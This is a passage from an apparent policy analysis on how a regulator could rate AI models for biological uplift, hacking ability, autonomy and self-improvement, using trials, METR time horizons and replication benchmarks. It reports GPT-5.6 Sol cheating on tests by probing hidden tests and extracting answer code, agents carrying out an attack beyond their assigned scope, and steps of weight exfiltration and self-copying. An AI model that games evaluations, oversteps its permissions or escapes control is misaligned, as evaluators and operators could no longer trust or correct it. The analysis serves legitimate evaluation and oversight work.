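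The number of attempts can also depend on the model, because more people can try if the model takes less expertise to use. NTIA also considers the possibility that AI would let smaller teams make a weapon with less coordination. More groups might then try, even if their members were no more skilled than before.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published in February, describes what was then the largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen for dangerous requests.

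The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a type that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The models made no detectable difference to this outcome, but with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

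Other results were better for the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. In an unplanned analysis that combined all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes values below 1, which would mean that AI made success less likely.

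Novices gained far more from language models on written problems than in the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that people with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of biology problems as people with only the internet. The AI users also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. Most of the models were from the same period as those in the laboratory trial. Accuracy on written problems and success in a laboratory are different quantities, but the gap is a good reason not to use a test score in a harm estimate without adjusting it.

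Part of the explanation may be that novices can't tell when a model is wrong. The models in the laboratory trial often gave incorrect answers about which DNA and materials to use. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Some participants also used the models poorly. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and in Zhang and colleagues' study the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

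The trial could overstate the danger from real attackers because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and because the participants did the tasks without having to combine them into one project. It could also understate the danger because attackers might be more practised with AI, and because newer models are more capable. Nobody knows which error is larger.

The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running (METR, 2026). The METR post, written by one of the trial's authors, proposes running such trials about every six months to check the quicker tests that developers use for each release. This could work for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can tighten the safeguards if a trial turns out badly, but it would not work for a model whose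 weights anyone can download.

The trial also provides little direct evidence about experts. Testing whether AI helps a team of specialists design something new would be much harder, as the post acknowledges, because specialists are harder to recruit and there is no established procedure to assess their work against.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a practice network called The Last Ones to test how well AI models can hack. An attacker must complete 32 steps to get from a first look around to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude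 Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the success rate doubled between versions. But the newer version also completed a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Both versions of Anthropic's model had the same name, so an agency's certificate should identify the exact version the agency tested.

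AISI gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. The network had no defenders or defensive software, and AISI did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Tern's mark has the same limitation. The practice hospital might fairly closely resemble a small clinic with nobody watching its network, but it would not resemble a large hospital with a security team.

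AISI tested the model alone, without human volunteers. The uplift question matters less for hacking than for biology, because an attacker whose model can do all 32 steps needs little skill. The number of attempted attacks becomes more important, since many more people can give a model an instruction than can break into a network themselves.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI choose a level

Anthropic calls its thresholds for known and new chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2, respectively. CB-1 assumes basic technical training, and *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the definitions, gives an undergraduate science degree as an example. Many participants in the laboratory trial had roughly that level of training. They got no significant benefit on the main outcome, yet Anthropic treats its 2026 models Mythos 5 and Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. This is consistent with the trial result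 because the models are newer than those tested in the trial and Anthropic applies the stricter protections when it can't rule the danger out.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thinks that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Whether that counts as crossing the threshold depends on its wording, which Anthropic has changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to describe a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support. It now requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Under the old wording, Mythos 5 might well have crossed the threshold, since a model can help a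 team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. For this reason, an agency should write its own definitions and apply any change to models it has already rated.

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for hacking in two ways. It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that Astra had reached it.

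Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it made a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. On this test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

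The experts tested Astra against hardened software, so their results are better evidence about defended targets than AISI's. But the definition refers to "many" critical systems, and the announcement describes only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether success against those two would carry over to others, and it chose the stricter level. In the terms suggested earlier for an agency's marks, Astra went from "not ruled out" to "demonstrated" in less than a month.

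Neither company's level requires an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die. This makes the levels quicker to assign and easier for an outsider to check. It also means two models at the same level could pose very different risks, for example if one is available only to a few vetted companies and the other is free to download.

### Safeguards on and off

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after designating it Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the protections the company had added, including training against harmful requests and monitoring for unauthorised actions. The release is consistent with the designation because the designation is about what the model can do, while the release depends on what users can get it to do.

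OpenAI measured Astra's hacking ability using access reserved for advanced security work, which most users don't get. In a separate test of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try again after a refusal, so this rate is not the share of attackers Astra would stop. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses filters and account monitoring, so the true chance could be much lower.

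The agency gives its marks with the safeguards off, so they show what could be done by a thief with the weights or a customer who got around the filters. To decide whether Northmere may release Tern, the agency also needs results with the safeguards on, which show what an ordinary customer could do today. If the agency treated OpenAI's Critical level as a 4 and kept its rule that a 4 bars release, Astra could not have been released, however good its safeguards were.

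Some tests mix a model's capability with the effect of its safeguards. When Zhang and colleagues ran models alone on one set of problems, they counted each refusal as a zero, so a low score could mean that a model could not answer or that it refused to. Hong and colleagues reduced this problem by switching off the safety classifiers. Safeguards may not have made much difference to Zhang and colleagues' volunteers, since 89.6 percent reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

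Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards on Fable for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. An agency that tested only Fable 5.1 as sold could give the model a low score for capacity for harm, though it would score the same model much higher if it tested Mythos 5.1.

### Calculating expected harm

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 groups a year attempt a biological attack, 1 percent of them succeed, and each success kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is

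10 attempts × 0.01 chance of success × 1,000 deaths = 100 a year

Now suppose that all 10 groups use Tern, and that it raises their chance of success by the same factor as in the laboratory trial, about 1.4. The expected number of deaths becomes 140, but it could be as low as 74 or as high as 262 if we use the ends of the trial's interval. If the agency had set cut-offs at 100 and 200 deaths, this range would span three tiers.

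The trial estimated the effect on a typical laboratory task. It does not show that the result applies to whole attacks, in which an attacker would also have to obtain materials, avoid detection and use the weapon. The calculation shows only how wide the range would be if the result did apply to them.

Hong and colleagues' model gives a 14.5 percent probability that AI does not help, which would put the total at 100 or below. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is also about a 13 percent chance that the total is above 200. So even if all the invented figures were exactly right, the agency would have more than a one in four chance of being wrong if it put Tern in the middle tier.

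The answer also depends on which of the trial's results the agency uses. The same statistical model gave an uplift of 1.32 for the three core tasks combined, which would give 132 deaths. The raw success rates, 5.2 and 6.6 percent, give a ratio of 0.79 and a total of 79 deaths. Northmere would prefer the last figure, so the agency should decide which analysis to use before anyone sees the results.

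Another flaw in setting the tier by total deaths is that 100 of the 140 deaths would be expected without Tern. Software that adds no deaths, such as a spellchecker, would therefore score 100, on the edge of the middle tier. The agency should instead count the deaths that Tern adds, which are 40 in the central estimate, with a range from 26 fewer to 162 more, and set its cut-offs to match. This would also make the effect of safeguards easier to see. If Northmere's filters removed nine-tenths of the uplift, added deaths would fall from 40 to 4, while total deaths would fall only from 140 to 104.

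The invented figures are a bigger problem than the trial's interval. The total would fall from 140 to 28 with 2 attempts a year, and rise to 700 with 50. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives some idea of how much informed people disagree about such things. They surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. They asked for the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage.

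The median answer was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent. The top of that range is 200 times the bottom, while the top of the laboratory trial's interval is only about 3.5 times the bottom. A larger trial would narrow the laboratory interval, but better information about attackers might improve the final estimate more.

Before the trial's results came out, the median virologist predicted that 40 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and the median superforecaster predicted 16 percent. In fact, 5.2 percent did. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence that superforecasters are better at such questions, but it suggests that an agency should not rely on virologists alone. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

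Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to suppose that a future trial found that 25 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5 percent of those without it. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7 percent, so a fivefold gain in the laboratory only slightly more than doubled the estimate. If the forecasters are right, applying the whole 1.4 to Tern's attackers overstates the increase.

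The calculation could also be too low, because it assumes that Tern doesn't tempt anyone new. If the number of attempts rose by a factor of 1.4 as well, from 10 to 14, the total would be 196 deaths, just under the agency's upper cut-off. No trial with volunteers can measure that increase, so the agency would have to get its estimate from people who study terrorist groups.

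## Measuring autonomy

That calculation counted only deaths from deliberate attacks, but a system that works alone can also do harm that nobody intended. People use the word "autonomy" for three properties: how long a task a system can finish by itself, what its operator lets it access, and how closely anyone checks its work. Tern's mark of 2 covers only task length.

A system can be high on one of these and low on another. The table compares Tern in two jobs with a much simpler program that the stockbroker Knight Capital ran in 2012.

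| System | Task it can finish alone | What it may touch | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tern at the clinic | About half of day-long software jobs | Draft letters | A receptionist reads every letter |
| Tern at the power company | The same | Control-room software | Little or none overnight |
| Knight Capital's order software | None, since it followed fixed rules | The firm's money and the stock exchanges | Staff took 45 minutes to stop it |

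Knight's software would have received the lowest possible mark on a test of skill, but after a faulty update it sent millions of unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2013 that the firm had lost more than $460 million.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes for a 50 percent success rate.

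METR first measures how long people take to complete tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person succeeded in 4 hours and another in 16, the task would count as √(4 × 16) = 8 hours long.

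METR then connects the model to a set of tools and has it attempt each task six times. Software can grade the results, because every task has a clear criterion for success. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 1/2.

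Suppose the fit for Tern gives h = 8 hours and k = 2. Tern would then succeed at 94 percent of 2-hour tasks, 80 percent of 4-hour tasks, 50 percent of 8-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks. Its 50 percent horizon is 8 hours and its 80 percent horizon is 4 hours.

Neither rate is good enough for a control room. On the same curve, Tern would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of up to about 48 minutes. If k were 1 instead of 2, the 50 percent horizon would still be 8 hours, but the 99 percent horizon would be under 5 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one accurately would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

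A 50 percent horizon describes an average across tasks, and a model's success rate on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who knew which tasks the model always completed could rely on it for those far more than the average suggests.

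The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can run unattended. Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps, are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A supervisor may therefore have much less than 8 hours to notice a mistake in a task that would take a person 8 hours.

### The latest horizons

METR's set of tasks has become too easy for the best models. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The model's 80 percent horizon was about 4 hours, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam.

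The set, called Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person 8 hours or more. METR (2026) measured human times for 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. The choice of statistical method also matters more as fewer tasks remain difficult. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

Errors in the human times could matter more. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly change their rate of growth. METR's data are therefore better for tracking progress than for deciding whether a particular model has passed a fixed number of hours, as a tier requires.

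Multiplying task length by the same factor can increase difficulty by a little or a lot. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An agency should avoid putting a cut-off between 2 and 30 minutes, because a small improvement could move a model past it.

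On 20 November, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. An agency should record which set of tasks a time horizon was measured on, since a model's results on the old and new sets may differ.

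### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Time Horizon 1.1 in June 2026 and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

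METR calculated the 50 percent horizon in three ways. Suppose the agency gives an autonomy mark of 2 below 40 hours, a working week, and a 3 from there up. If Sol's other two marks were both 2, the highest-mark rule would give these tiers:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 2 |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 3 |
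| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | 3 |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Scored this way, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Each way of handling attempts in which the model cheated has a different flaw. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

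The intervals make the tiers even less certain. The interval for 11.3 hours reaches the cut-off, and the interval for 71 hours extends far below it. An error in the human times could also change the tier. Dividing 71 hours by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 gives 31 hours, which would put Sol back in Tier 2.

METR still judged Sol using further test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. These suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, so METR concluded that it would not enable fully automated AI research. This seems a reasonable way to judge one model, but a developer could challenge a tier based on it, because the trend shows what to expect of a typical new model and Sol might have been an exception.

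The agency should decide how to score cheating before the test, and also report the results under the other scoring methods. For Sol, it should record a 3 as "not ruled out" and ask for a new test on tasks that are harder to exploit. It should also report the cheating rate separately, because a model that gets around a test's rules may get around a customer's rules too, and a time horizon doesn't show this however the agency scores the attempts.

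Another problem with a 40-hour cut-off is that METR considers Time Horizon 1.1 unreliable for measurements above 16 hours. The agency could use that task set to show that a weak model is below the cut-off, but it would need longer tasks, with measured human times, to show that a strong model is above it.

### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with more complete instructions than most jobs do. The people whose work METR times know little about the project beforehand, so METR compares a 2-hour task to 2 hours of work by a new hire. An employee who already knew the code might finish much sooner.

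OpenAI has published how often its agents succeed at tasks from its own researchers' work, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By November, the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of 4 to 8 hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs, but at 25 percent of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

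Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He concludes that METR's chart badly misrepresents current abilities, because extrapolating from it gives an 80 percent horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

Part of that gap arises because the two figures are based on different people's time. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people METR timed, which would still leave a gap of about threefold. His benchmark figure is also extrapolated from a general index of AI ability, so error in the extrapolation could explain some of the remaining gap. But other evidence also suggests a gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026)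 tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

These results give good reason to doubt that a model with a 40-hour horizon could replace an engineer for a week. They are less reassuring about hacking. An attacker can usually tell whether a password works or a server has stopped, so breaking into a network gives some of the clear feedback that METR's tasks do. When scoring a model's capacity to do damage on its own, the agency should probably give the test horizon more weight than the office results.

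### Rating by permission

An agency could avoid much of this uncertainty by rating what an operator allows an agent to do. In an opinion piece for Common Dreams, Gleb Tsipursky, who helps organisations adopt AI, argues that the law should tie safeguards to an agent's authority. An assistant that summarises memos would face light rules, while an agent that can change infrastructure or make purchases would need stricter controls, such as human approval for high-impact actions.

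The agency could turn four of the permissions he lists into a checklist:

| Permission | Low | High | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | No logins, or read-only access to one system | Administrator access to live systems | The accounts the agent can use |
| Code execution | None | Runs its own programs on company machines | Whether a harmless program runs from the agent's account |
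| Network access | None, or a short list of addresses | The open internet | Whether the agent's machine can reach an unlisted address |
| Spending | None, or a small cap | Can commit money without approval | Limits set at the bank or cloud provider |

An inspector could complete this for the clinic in an afternoon and would rate its system low in every row. The power company, using the same model, would rate high on at least credentials. Tsipursky points out that authority is easier to observe than intelligence, because a system either can or cannot reach a protected database. The inspector would still need to consider the rows in combination, because an agent with a small budget and internet access might rent a server elsewhere and run programs there, even if it were blocked from running any on the company's own machines.

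A list of permissions can badly understate what an agent can reach, because agents don't always stay within their permissions. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned scope and carried it out anyway. A checklist of what OpenAI had authorised would have shown no access to Hugging Face's systems. Tsipursky uses the breach to argue for limits on authority, and it does support enforcing them.

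The inspector should rate the access an agent could get, including by breaking through a barrier. That access depends on the model's skill, so checking permissions can't replace testing capabilities. A filter that blocks unlisted addresses may be enough for a model that can't find software flaws, but Tern found a flaw in the practice hospital that no one had planted. For a model like Tern, the agency could treat every connected system as within reach unless specialists had tried to break the barrier and failed.

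Because Tern's permissions depend on where it is used, the agency could include its time horizon in the model's rating and require a separate permission check only for dangerous uses, such as control rooms. If every use required a check, the agency would have to inspect even the clinics that use Tern to draft letters.

### Levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out a five-level scale for human checking, with each level defined by what the user does while the agent works.

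| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent plan and work together |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs permission for a risky step |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can watch or stop it |

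Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A developer could build a very capable model into a Level 1 product or a weak one into a Level 5 product. They also propose certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. These certificates would suit an agency that rates uses separately from models.

The levels describe the role a designer has given the user, but a tired or busy user may not perform it. Suppose the power company makes its night operator the approver for Tern, and Tern asks for approval 5,000 times in an eight-hour shift. The operator has less than six seconds for each request. Cutting the requests to 50 would leave almost ten minutes for each, but Tern would have to correctly identify the 50 risky steps.

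Inspectors can test how well the operator checks requests, as Boeing should have tested its pilots with all the alarms sounding. They could connect Tern to a copy of the control software, mix 50 harmful requests in with the ordinary ones and count how many the operator rejects. If the operator approves most of the harmful requests, the agency should rate the control room at Level 5, even if the company's manual describes the operator as an approver.

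## Measuring the ability to modify or improve itself

An operator passes the control-room test with one version of Tern, so the result may soon be out of date if Tern can rewrite its own instructions or help Northmere build a better model. People use "self-improvement" for several abilities, and each needs its own test.

| Ability | What changes | What an auditor can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Changing its own instructions, memory or tools | The software around the model | Results before and after the model rewrites its notes |
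| Retraining its own weights | The model itself | Whether it can improve a copy of itself on a fixed budget |
| Copying itself to other machines | The number of copies and who controls them | How much of an escape it completes in a closed network |
| Doing the research that builds a successor | The next model | The company's research records, computing logs and staff |

Many agents keep notes for later sessions, usually harmlessly. Tern, for example, might note that a clinic prefers large print. But if the same file contains the rule that Tern must ask before sending a letter, Tern could delete the rule, and the clinic would no longer be running the approved configuration. To measure whether the notes improve Tern's skill, an auditor could give it 400 jobs, wiping its notes after each one, then 400 similar jobs while letting it keep them. If its success rate rose from 50 to 60 percent, the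 notes probably helped, since chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 7 points.

To retrain itself, Tern would need access to its weights and enough chips. By the usual formula, retraining on a billion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹ = 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, or one twenty-thousandth of Tern's original training. A cluster of 64 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish in a little over a day. That much training could teach Tern a narrow skill or remove its refusals, but it probably wouldn't make Tern more capable in general. A law that covered only very large training runs would not apply to retraining on this scale.

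### Replication tests

Copying can put Tern where Northmere can't shut it down, though it doesn't make Tern more capable. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 800 gigabytes, which a thief or the model itself could send over a one-gigabit connection in under two hours.

AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, divides replication into obtaining money and computing power, getting the model's weights out, installing them on a new machine and keeping them running. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models tested. In 15 of the families, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it managed this in 9 families. The models could rent cloud computers and steal weights behind simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and keeping a copy running reliably. AISI concluded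 that none of them posed a credible threat of replicating itself. It later reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

Scoring a model on the best of ten attempts is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7 percent of the time has a 52 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This makes sense if the model can keep trying unnoticed, but it overstates the danger if the first failure sets off an alarm. Passing the separate tasks also doesn't show that a model could complete the whole escape. A model with a 50 percent chance at each of the four stages would get through all of them about 6 percent of the time, if the stages were independent and it had one attempt at each.

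### Why building a successor is a property of a company

Building a successor takes staff, computing power and permission to run experiments, as well as a capable model. Northmere might give its model Tern 50,000 chips and let it start experiments without approval. A university with the same weights and eight chips could get useful code from Tern, but it could not build a new frontier model. Northmere could also speed up its research without changing Tern, by giving the model more chips or requiring fewer approvals.

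The agency should therefore base Tern's self-modification mark on what the model can do in a standard set-up, so that the mark doesn't change whenever Northmere buys more chips. It should use the company's rating to record how much of Northmere's research Tern is doing.

### Tests of research tasks

Anthropic asks its models to speed up code that trains a small language model. An earlier Claude model made the code about 3 times as fast, and a later one made it 52 times as fast. Anyone can check the result by timing the program, which makes this a good test of one kind of engineering. But a frontier developer's engineers have usually removed much of the waste from their own training code already, so there is less left for a model to improve. The test also leaves out other parts of research, such as choosing what to train and deciding whether the result means anything.

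OpenAI made a broader claim in September 2026, when it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still had to intervene in more than half of its agents' successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours. An auditor would have to find out how much those people did, because correcting a file name and redesigning an experiment both count as interventions.

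Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result. Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, but they are a reason not to treat a high engineering score as evidence that a model can do research alone. These failures don't contradict OpenAI's claim, because people still set the intern's direction.

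### Shares of work and staff estimates

Anthropic also tracks the share of its AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. The share was below 1 percent in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made these ratings and might have overstated Claude's role or misidentified who made the important decisions. An auditor could draw 400 tasks at random and have people rate them without seeing the models' ratings. If they also found a share of 26 percent, the sampling error would be about 4 percentage points in either direction.

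The agency would also have to specify how to weight the tasks. If Claude led 26 one-hour tasks and people led 74 eight-hour tasks, Claude's share would be 26 percent by number of tasks but 4 percent by hours. A company could choose the lower figure to look less automated or the higher one to impress investors.

Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this doesn't mean they did 8 times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But he calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. This is his own view, and some of his colleagues disagree.

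Staff's own estimates are much larger. People using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. In METR's own survey in May (METR, 2026), people reported a median threefold increase in speed, but only a 1.4-fold to twofold increase in the value of their work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew from past studies that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

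### Measuring the pace of progress

An auditor compares the current rate of progress with an earlier one to find out whether it has doubled. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt. Over 11 weeks, METR examined unreleased models' scores, computing records and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

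Much of the public case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier estimate, published with Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. An auditor who tested only products on sale would have missed part of the acceleration.

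The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. If a company's index grew by 15 points a year in the past and now grows by 28.5, its pace has risen by a factor of 1.9. But if the earlier period was unusually slow and 20 points a year is more typical, the factor is only 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR raised this possibility about its own baseline and cautioned that an index of easily checked tasks might exaggerate the real improvement.

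Even a real doubling might be unrelated to automated research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. People can invent better training methods without an AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

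Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable argument against publishing them, but a government agency would need to see them before basing a tier on the result.

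### When the measures disagree

In August, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code and leading a quarter of its AI research. The company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Both statements could be true, because if a quarter of the research took no time and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would take three-quarters as long and so be only about 1.33 times as fast.

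The share of work that Claude leads can also understate its effect, because Claude helps with work that people lead. Anthropic staff told METR that this help, rather than fully autonomous work, was the main source of the acceleration. A company could therefore double its pace even if its models led almost none of the work.

Experiments add another limit. Researchers who write code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the same chips. One simple model of research multiplies the contributions of labour and computing, each raised to a power:

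pace = labourᵃ × computing¹⁻ᵃ

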